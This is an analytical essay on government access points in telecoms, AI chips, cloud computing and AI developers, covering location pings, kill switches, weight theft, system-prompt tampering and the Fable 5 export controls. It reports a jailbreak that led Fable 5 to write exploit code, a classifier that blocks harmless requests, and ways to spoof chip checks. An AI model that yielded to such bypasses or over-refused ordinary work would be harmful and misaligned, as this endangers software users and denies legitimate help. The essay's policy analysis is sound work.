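A return to the January ruling looks unlikely for now. A Senate committee advanced another Republican nominee to the FCC in November, and her confirmation would give the party a 3–1 majority, according to CyberScoop's *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (2026).

### Lawful hacking

In *Lawful Hacking*, Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau (2014) proposed that police carry out wiretap orders by breaking into suspects' devices through existing security flaws. The FBI was already doing this on a small scale, with little public or legal scrutiny. They argued that software will always have such flaws, and that a wiretap mandate adds new ones to every network without removing the old ones.

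They acknowledged that police hacking has drawbacks too. Police who depend on software flaws may not want companies to fix them. If police buy flaws, they fund a market where many of the other buyers and sellers are criminals. Local forces may lack the skill to use the flaws, and some attempts will fail. Criminals could also obtain and reuse a hacking tool, or it could spread beyond its target, as the Stuxnet worm did.

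Bellovin and colleagues wanted police to report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they discovered it, so that police would not build up the stock of unreported flaws that Levy and Robinson later objected to. Makers take time to fix flaws and users take time to install the fixes, so police could still use a flaw for a while after reporting it. The proposal works less well the faster companies fix their software, and worst against suspects who install every update promptly. Police working on an important case would also be tempted to delay their report, so someone would have to enforce the rule.

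Mass surveillance is harder with lawful hacking than with a mandate, because police have to break into one device at a time. Lawful hacking also puts no wiretap function in the carrier's network that a foreign state could take over. But it involves no carrier employee who might refuse an improper request, and it leaves the carrier with no record of the tap. The Predator case in Greece shows how hard it can be to establish who hacked a phone.

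Alan Rozenshtein came to favour lawful hacking partly because it has held up well, but that could change if phones become much harder to hack. His other reason, the breach of CALEA systems, would still apply.

### Responsibly managed encryption

The FBI prefers what it calls "responsibly managed encryption", which protects messages from outsiders but lets the company that runs the service decrypt them under a court order. An FBI official recommended it to the public after Salt Typhoon. It would have protected people from hackers who could see only the carriers' networks, because the carriers would not have held the keys.

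A company that held the keys, or had another way to decrypt messages, would become the new target. Many services, including most email, already work this way, so the risk is familiar. But people who now use end-to-end encryption would have to trust the company to keep intruders from using a decryption ability that the company does not have today.

The change would also be difficult. As Adida and colleagues explain, older internet calling systems let a central server see the encryption keys, but designers of newer ones prevented this for security reasons. A developer that regained access would have to check court orders, supervise the employees who could decrypt messages and defend the system against foreign intelligence services. Adida and colleagues thought only the largest companies could do this properly. Once a company had given one government access, others would demand it too, including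 some with corrupt officials or close ties to criminals.

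## Proposed access points in AI chips and cloud computing

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's, in data centres that can hold many thousands of them. Many AI developers rent these chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments that want to control who gets advanced AI have therefore looked for ways to monitor the chips or the cloud companies' systems.

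The proposals differ in what they would let an outsider do, and some resemble a wiretap interface much more closely than others.

| What the outsider could do | Closest part of a wiretap system | What capture would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Learn where a chip is | A phone's location data | A partial map of who has AI chips, and a way to hide smuggled ones |
| Learn how much computing a customer uses | Call data | Who is training large models, when and on what scale |
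| Read the customer's data | Call content | Training data and finished models |
| Switch the chip off | None | The power to stop other people's work |

A wiretap only copies communications, so the phone cases do little to predict how intruders would use an off switch. The hackers behind Salt Typhoon could listen for months because nobody noticed them. Shutting down a data centre would reveal the intrusion at once, so a hostile state would probably save that ability for a crisis.

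### The Chip Security Act

Smugglers get around US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in December 2026.

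The Act would require companies to verify that exported chips have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed on 3 December.

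Five days later, Representative Mike Rogers released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so chip tracking has a good chance of becoming law.

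The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga filed in June, sets out how the tracking would work. Negotiators may have changed details since then, though Faisal describes the measure that Scott approved in similar terms. Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sold abroad, but only those for data centres. The requirement would not cover chips inside the United States.

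The mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the customer has permission to keep the chips
- periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all the chips
- "ping-based location verification", in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location
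- any other method that gives Commerce enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Of these methods, only the ping clearly needs an access point. Sending an inspector to count the chips in a data centre, for example, does not create one. CALEA gave carriers no option without an access point. Commerce could also require different methods in different regions, so an attacker who learned to defeat one would not automatically defeat the others.

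Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this is also a standard problem in nuclear inspections. If audits prove easy to fool, Commerce will have more reason to rely on pings.

### How a location ping works

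The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it should hold and returns the signed number. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the answer took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays.

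Whether a ping is precise enough depends on where the server is. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China, about 2,000 kilometres away. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is much closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that pings can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. That would require a round trip of less than a millisecond, so someone would have to run servers close to the customers' data centres.

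A smuggler can delay the chip's answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot send a signal faster than light. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to copy its secret key to a machine in Singapore, so the scheme depends on keeping that key inside the chip.

### What an attacker would gain from the ping

An attacker who controlled only the servers would see which chips responded, from which internet addresses and how quickly. Over time this would show roughly where a company or a foreign ministry keeps its chips and how many it has. A spy could use that information, though a large data centre is hard to hide anyway. The responses would contain nothing about the work the chips were doing, whereas an intruder who controls a wiretap system can listen to the prime minister's calls.

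The attacker could also falsify the results. A false confirmation would hide a smuggled chip, and a false alarm could start an investigation of an honest company. A state that depends on smuggled chips would probably value false confirmations more than anything it could learn from the servers.

The software on the chip's side is more dangerous. If an attacker replaced the ping program with their own, they could do whatever the program's privileges allowed, which on a badly designed system might include reading the customer's data or stopping the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that ping software would run separately from the customer's work and could not see it or slow it down. That would be a good design, but the bill does not require it. Huizenga's text only states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity,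 and tells Commerce to prioritize reducing security risks when it develops later, "enhanced" mechanisms.

This risk looks smaller when compared with the risk that would exist without the mandate. Nvidia already distributes software that runs its chips and offers a way for a chip to prove its identity and configuration to a remote computer. An intruder who could issue fake Nvidia updates would not need a location ping. If the ping used the same channels, as its supporters propose, the mandate would give intruders one more program to search for flaws. If Commerce required a separate channel, they would have considerably more to search.

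### The government's list of chips

Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip it covers, including the chip's location and current user. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips.

The June text would leave the government free to create the record, so it does not guarantee that "the data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report", as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund assures critics it will. Commerce might never create the record, as Rehman complains. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it would help to verify a future treaty on AI.

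This record might attract spies more than the ping would. Like the FBI's surveillance records, it would combine information from many companies in one government system. A smuggler who stole it could look up which serial numbers Commerce believed it could account for, much as a spy service can check a stolen list of targets for its agents' phone numbers. The smuggler could then safely keep using chips that were missing from their registered address but not yet under suspicion.

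Some of this information would exist without the Act, since Nvidia and its distributors know whom they sold to, and Commerce keeps applications for export licences. But sales records go out of date when someone resells a chip. A current record of every chip's location would be new, and it would help thieves as well as Commerce find the chips.

### What the kill-switch clause does

Under a clause in Huizenga's text of the bill, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. Supporters say that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause is narrower than that.

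Commerce could not claim that the Act required it to mandate a kill switch, but whether it could choose to mandate one is less clear. The Act would require an assessment, within two years, of methods that include preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, which a kill switch would do. Commerce could then add enhanced mechanisms. Another line in the same list preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other export laws.

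A court would probably take the clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches, and a department that imposed one would face a difficult lawsuit. But the clause is not an explicit ban, which would state that Commerce "may not require" a kill switch. It also does not stop a manufacturer from adding one by choice or under pressure.

Pressure could come from the question of who controls the ping. Supporters of the ping say the chip's owner would control the software. That is an advantage over a hidden wiretap, because the owner could inspect an open ping program and watch what it sends.

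But a smuggler owns the chips too, and could turn the program off. Commerce would then know only that a chip had stopped responding, and would have to send someone to find it, possibly in China. If this went on for a few years, officials would have good reason to ask for software that the owner cannot remove, and then for chips that stop working when they do not respond. Some researchers have already proposed chips that need regular renewal of a digital licence to keep running. An attacker could disable such chips by blocking the renewals, without stealing the key to the system.

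### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

The best-known case against such controls is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers will eventually find, and that customers will stop trusting US technology that contains one. Nvidia compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip.

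The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, a year and a half before Congress passed CALEA. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt phone calls with a secret algorithm. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy of that key between two federal agencies. At the start of every call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only the government could read it. Police with a wiretap order could ask the two agencies for their halves of the chip's key, combine them and decrypt the conversation.

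In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed how to get around this. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid block, but it checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. There were only 65,536 possible codes, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police. Clipper found few buyers outside the government, which abandoned it within a few years.

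Nvidia says that Clipper's flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with it. A criminal could have done so to avoid a wiretap, but Blaze's method did not let a stranger listen to anyone's calls. No theft of the keys came to light, and hardly anyone used the chip long enough to make them worth stealing. Clipper is therefore poor evidence that spies will take over an access point. It is much better evidence for Nvidia's other claim, that customers avoid products with government access built in. It also suggests that owners of AI chips will find ways to cheat a location check, which is a bigger problem for the bill's supporters than for Nvidia.

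Nvidia's argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against the Chip Security Act, which offers audits as an alternative and does not call for hardware changes. The company's post lists CT scanners, air traffic systems and casino machines that depend on its chips, but Huizenga's version of the bill excludes chips not meant for data centres.

### The bill's supporters and the chip industry

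The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location ping would not be a second Clipper chip because it needs only a software update, it cannot read data, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper's design was classified. The inability to read data matters most, because Clipper existed to give the government the content of calls, and someone with both halves of a chip's key could have read every call that chip encrypted. The reliance on software is less reassuring, since an attacker can alter software remotely more easily than hardware.

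The group also reports the objections of the semiconductor and technology trade associations in order to rebut them. The associations say that nobody has tested location checks "at a global deployment scale", that many data centres have no outside network connection, and that tracking will make US chips less attractive to foreign buyers.

Audits would solve the problem for data centres without a connection. The demand for large-scale testing is harder to meet because, as the group points out, nobody can test a system on that scale without deploying it. Prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips, but attackers would try far harder to break an access point built into every exported chip than anyone has tried to break a prototype.

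Neither side in the dispute over foreign buyers can yet prove its predictions. The group argues that the US could safely allow more exports if it knew where the chips were, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to consider relaxing the rules for chips with tracking. The text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they burden US companies too much and enough foreign chips without tracking are on the market. Chip companies have an interest in the outcome because they earn money on a chip even if a smuggler later takes it to China. The Action Fund also has an interest because it campaigns for the bill.

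Nvidia has been more willing than the trade associations to accept that the tracking requirements are feasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said the company had told him privately that they were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass, and the conversation was private, but his account is believable because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's 2025 post was mostly about security, and a feasible system can still be insecure.

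On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track chips for US government audits. In 2025 Nvidia had defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, but under the new plan it would no longer be optional for these customers. Congress has not yet passed the Act. If Nvidia carries out the plan, many chips abroad will be traceable even if the Act never passes, and an intruder in Nvidia's systems could steal their locations.

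### China and the H20

At the end of July 2025, a few days before Nvidia published its post, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be weak enough to sell to China under US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

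China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise doubts about the H20 whether or not it believed them. It also dislikes the legislation, and called the three chip measures a threat to global supply chains when they moved towards the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Still, the worry about the H20 was not absurd, since the US would be unlikely to buy telephone switches that responded to queries from a server in Beijing.

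Buyers in friendly countries also have reason to worry. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, so Congress would be voting for an access point whose risks fall almost entirely on foreigners. Vodafone Greece faced a similar risk from Ericsson's wiretap function. Even with the exemption, the risk may not stay abroad, because Nvidia, like Ericsson, might prefer to maintain one version of its software for everyone.

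### Reporting what cloud customers do

Tracking a chip does little to stop a Chinese company from renting it over the internet. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a law journal article, lists what the companies would have had to report: that the training run had taken place, and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

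The rule covered large models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as fraud by impersonation, attacks that overload websites, or misinformation. Commerce left open how to decide whether a model had such capabilities. The proposal carried out an order by President Joe Biden, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, while the rule was still a draft.

The defence bill may bring back part of the idea. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld). A cloud company can hardly tell whether customers need a licence without identifying them.

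Usage figures are informative even without the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a very large model, and about three times the 10^25 threshold that the EU's 2024 AI Act set for models with "systemic risk". A foreign spy with these figures could see that a company was preparing a major model months before anyone announced it, and could use that knowledge to decide whose staff to recruit or whose network to attack.

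Cloud companies keep these figures for billing, much as phone companies keep call data, so hackers could steal them with or without a reporting law. The law would add a government copy that combines data on the customers of competing companies.

A regulator cannot tell from the figures what a customer is training, though, because a chatbot and a climate model can use the same number of chips for the same number of days. The regulator will be tempted to look at the data to tell them apart, which Lu opposes.

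### Lu's distinction and the constitution

Lu, who graduated from Stanford Law School in 2025, thinks it is probably constitutional to require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. She thinks it may not be constitutional to make them open a customer's data or judge whether a model is dangerous. She argues that the 2024 proposal went beyond usage figures because a company could not assess a model's capabilities without looking at its inputs or training data. Her criticism is fair, although Commerce did not explicitly tell companies to open customers' files.

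Giving a government access to data in cloud services would often take new technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft customers can keep the only keys. All three companies also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware isolates data even while a program is using it, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it. To read such data, a government would have to make the companies weaken this protection or build a way around it.

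An intruder who captured that access could take a customer's training data and a copy of the finished model, then run the model on their own computers indefinitely. A phone tap would give the intruder only conversations about the model. Of all the proposals for chips and clouds, this is the closest to a wiretap for call content, and its capture would probably do the most lasting commercial damage.

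Lu's first set of constitutional arguments comes from the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. She accepts that it may not protect usage figures, because the customer has already shared them with the cloud company. The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in 1979, when it held that police need no warrant to record the numbers a person dials with a pen register. In 2018 it made an exception for records of a phone's movements, which can reveal a great deal about someone's private life. Billing records for chip use reveal much less, so Lu is probably right about usage figures.

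She also makes a sound case that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, and that a cloud company may become an agent of the government if it searches customers' data only because a law requires it. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated private railways as agents of the government when they tested workers for drugs and alcohol under federal safety rules. But the court upheld the tests, without requiring warrants, because the public had a strong interest in safe trains. A government defending inspections of AI models would cite that case.

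The Fourth Amendment would also offer little protection to many of the customers whom the 2024 proposal singled out. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment did not protect a foreigner without substantial connections to the United States when US agents searched his homes in Mexico. A Chinese company renting chips from abroad would have trouble overcoming that ruling, though an American company whose data the Commerce Department accessed would have a much better case.

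Lu's second set of arguments is based on the First Amendment. She thinks a law requiring companies to report subjective judgements could compel them to speak. A federal appeals court gave this view some support in 2024, when it blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A cloud company would also be giving an opinion if it had to report whether a customer's model could help criminals, but not if it had to report how many hours of computing the customer used.

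Lu's boldest claim is that the government cannot make a company write decryption tools, because code is a form of expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, so the case ended before a court settled the question. Courts have accepted that code can be speech, but they have let governments regulate what it does. CALEA has required carriers to build wiretap functions since 1994, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. Lu can answer that CALEA does not require carriers to break encryption they have no key to, so a decryption mandate for cloud companies would go further than CALEA does.

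Congress could also try to avoid the compelled-speech question by forbidding cloud companies to sell AI computing with encryption that they cannot undo, and letting them decide how to comply. The compelled-speech argument would be weaker because no official would be dictating code, but customers would lose the same protection against intruders.

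## Proposed government access to AI developers and AI services

The chip and cloud measures would let a government see who has computing power and how they use it. AI companies have more direct evidence of what people do with AI, because they store users' conversations. They also hold the models themselves, including unreleased ones, and write the instructions that shape how a model answers.

### What an intruder could capture

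A wiretap captures only what a suspect says after a judge approves it, while a chat archive can go back as far as the account does, unless the user or the company has deleted the chats. An intruder in the archive could read what an official asked about an illness or a negotiating position, and could search every user's chats for a phrase. Chat records reveal less about who knows whom, because the user is talking to a company's computers, so a spy service that wanted to map an agency's contacts would learn more from the call records that Salt Typhoon stole.

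Theft of a model would be worse. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run it. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which an intruder sending out a gigabit a second could copy in less than five hours. A carrier can stop the listening by expelling an intruder, but an intruder expelled from an AI company would still have the copied model.

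The thief may also get a more dangerous model than the public has. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. Some of Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

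Control over a model's instructions has no equivalent in a wiretap. Many companies steer their chatbots with a system prompt, text that the model receives before each conversation and users normally don't see. Anyone who can edit it can change what the chatbot tells users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. People noticed quickly because the answers were so out of place. A more careful intruder could alter the answers on only one subject, or only for users at one ministry, and each user would have no unaltered answers to compare them with.

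### Chat records under US law

CALEA does not require AI companies to build wiretap access into their chatbots. Its exemption for information services closely fits a chatbot. The FCC applied CALEA only to the transmission side of broadband, and the company that runs a chatbot usually does not transmit its users' messages. The FCC would also struggle to classify a chatbot as a replacement for local phone service, since chatbots do not connect callers to each other.

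A suspect's broadband provider must be able to tap the connection, but chatbot apps encrypt what they send over it, so police would learn little more than that the suspect was using a chatbot, and when. A judge can still order live interception with the AI company's help, but police will seldom need it when the company has already stored the chats.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main law on access to stored records. It covers, among others, companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", a description that fits most chatbots well. Investigators can get a customer's name, payment details and login times with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. For some other account records, they need a court order based on specific facts. As written, the Act lets them read certain stored content without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held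 in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires one for emails. Large internet companies have generally insisted on warrants for content ever since, and OpenAI's published policy requires one for chats.

Forbes reported in October 2025 on what it described as the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child abuse website, who mentioned some prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. Investigators asked OpenAI who had typed them. A wiretap order starts from a known phone line, whereas this search started from the words and worked back to a person. Phone companies couldn't have done such a search because they don't keep recordings of everyone's calls. The prompts in this case were unusual enough to single out one user, but a search for a common question could expose thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything.

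Courts can also make AI companies keep more user data. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stopped applying to new chats that September. The judge issued it to preserve evidence, not for surveillance, but during those months an intruder could have found conversations that users thought were gone.

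An American intercept mandate for chatbots would therefore add less access and less risk than CALEA did for phones, because investigators can already get the chats and intruders could already steal them. A law that forced companies to keep chats for longer would do more damage, because it would leave more of them to steal. Whether or not Congress passes a mandate, AI companies that answer court orders will also build up records of surveillance targets, as Google did for Gmail.

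### Canada's Bill C-22

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-22 on 12 March 2026, and the bill had reached a Senate committee by November. Unlike CALEA, it has no exemption for information services. It covers "electronic service providers", and its definition of an electronic service includes creating, storing, processing or transmitting information by electronic means, all of which a chatbot does. The definition also covers foreign companies that serve people in Canada, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly fall under it.

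Under the bill, any electronic service provider would have a fairly light duty to give reasonable assistance when officials want to assess or test equipment that could give them access to information. Heavier duties would apply to "core providers", a class that the cabinet would define by regulation. The cabinet could require these companies to develop and install ways for authorised officials to access information, and to keep metadata (such as the time and origin of a login) for up to a year. An AI company would face duties like those in CALEA only if the cabinet put it in that class. Another part of the bill would let police ask a company, without a warrant, whether a particular person is its customer, but only telecoms providers would have to answer.

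The bill would not let the government make a core provider keep the content of what users send, so the government could not order an AI company to archive conversations. A core provider could also refuse a requirement that would stop it from fixing a systemic vulnerability. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that the government could define vulnerability so narrowly that this protection means little. He also points out that the bill requires companies to comply with orders unconditionally and lets orders override conflicting regulations. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, responds that US technology companies are misreading the safeguards and that the bill leaves encryption alone.

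The argument about encryption matters less for chatbots than for messaging apps. Signal, which threatened to leave Canada over the bill, cannot read its users' messages. Most AI companies can read chats, because their computers have to process the text to answer it. A tool that hands a suspect's chats to the police would not break any encryption, so a company would have trouble calling it a systemic vulnerability. However, an intruder with the right credentials could also use the tool.

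### The British order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it a way to access data that users had protected with end-to-end encryption in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The Washington Post revealed the order in February. The order was a technical capability notice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers can issue such a notice to make a company build or keep the means of carrying out warrants, and the recipient may not disclose it. According to press reports, the notice covered Apple users worldwide.

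Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users, which made their backups readable to Apple and to anyone who obtained Apple's access. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new demand, limited to British users.

Nobody captured anything in this case, but it shows that a mandate can weaken security before a company builds an access point. It also shows that the AI services with the strongest privacy protections could lose the most security. Apple runs some of its AI features on servers that it designed so that its own staff cannot read the requests, and other companies have begun to offer similar protection. A British notice or a Canadian regulation could remove the main feature that distinguishes these services,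 but it would reduce security only slightly for users of an ordinary chatbot, since the company can already read their chats.

### Early access under the 2026 executive order

The US government has concentrated on access to the models. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that tells officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". That period ends at the limited release, not at public release, so officials may see a model long before the public does.

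The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The trade publication Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's testing. But the order does not require anyone to hand over an unreleased model for testing, and it bars reading the section as authorizing compulsory licensing.

The order does not define "access". Officials might get an account for sending the model questions, or a copy of the weights. A careless or dishonest official with an account could misuse the model for a few weeks. Storing the weights on a government computer would give foreign states a second place to steal them from.

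The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked from a federal office would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

Outsiders can't judge those rules because the government has not published them. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials had finished the framework by early August, and notes that the order classifies the threshold for covered models but not the framework. The next day, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House still had no plans to publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the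 records and sued. The government sent it 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

The missing rules on use matter most, because the NSA would be testing models that it has good reason to want for its own work. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that tests whether a model can break into a common type of router also learns how to break into it. If the NSA kept that method for spying, this would be domestic capture under a framework that allows only evaluation, but authorised under one that allows both uses. Nobody outside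 the government and the participating companies can tell which uses the framework allows.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would make testing compulsory. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

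Testing before internal use would give officials more access to a company than the executive order does. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before anyone outside hears of it. An evaluator who works there would know what the model can do, roughly when it will be ready and perhaps how the company made it. That information would be valuable to rival companies and foreign intelligence services.

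The government would have both the access and the power to act. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would take 18 months to come into effect.

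In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process". Due process protects a company against an arbitrary ban but does little to stop an evaluator from copying a file or taking a job with a competitor. Those risks depend on what an evaluator's login can access and whether the company logs its use. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, so they can still add rules on access and logging to the bill.

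Two rival bills would give officials less direct access by relying on independent organisations to do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Both would still create an access point, but at the testing organisations. A small testing firm working for several developers would concentrate risk, much like the outside firms that run wiretaps for small carriers.

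### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

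HSF Kramer also reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview shortly after the executive order of 2 June and worked with officials to reduce the risks. If those dates are right, the preview lasted at most a week and took place before officials had written the framework. HSF Kramer gets at least one date wrong, placing the release of Mythos 5 in April. But Anthropic describes nearly two years of earlier cooperation with the government on testing models before release, so some kind of preview is plausible.

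The preview probably did not prompt the controls. According to Anthropic, they came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that the government was apparently surprised. If officials had found the same weakness during the preview, they would not have been surprised and could have raised it before the release. The preview may still have influenced them, since people who had seen what the model could do without safeguards might take a bypass more seriously, but the public accounts neither show this nor rule it out.

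Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers can check it.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which an older model answers instead. Government pressure therefore changed what Fable 5 would do for its users without any official editing the model's instructions. Anthropic announced the change and notifies users when it blocks a request,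 but users would get no such notice of a captured system prompt.

The Commerce Department dropped the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for government tests, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

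The episode is better evidence about government pressure than about previews. HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is really voluntary when the government can impose export controls without notice on a company that stays out. Cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which still lost its models for more than two weeks. HSF Kramer also cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved organisations.

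An official letter shut down two of the world's most capable models in an afternoon, with no need for an access point. People who worry about kill switches in chips usually imagine an intruder sending the signal. A foreign state could not have sent this letter, which is a real advantage over a kill switch. The order did lead to one new kind of data collection, though. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may record users' citizenship and nationality. Combined with users' chats, that information would be useful to a spy service.

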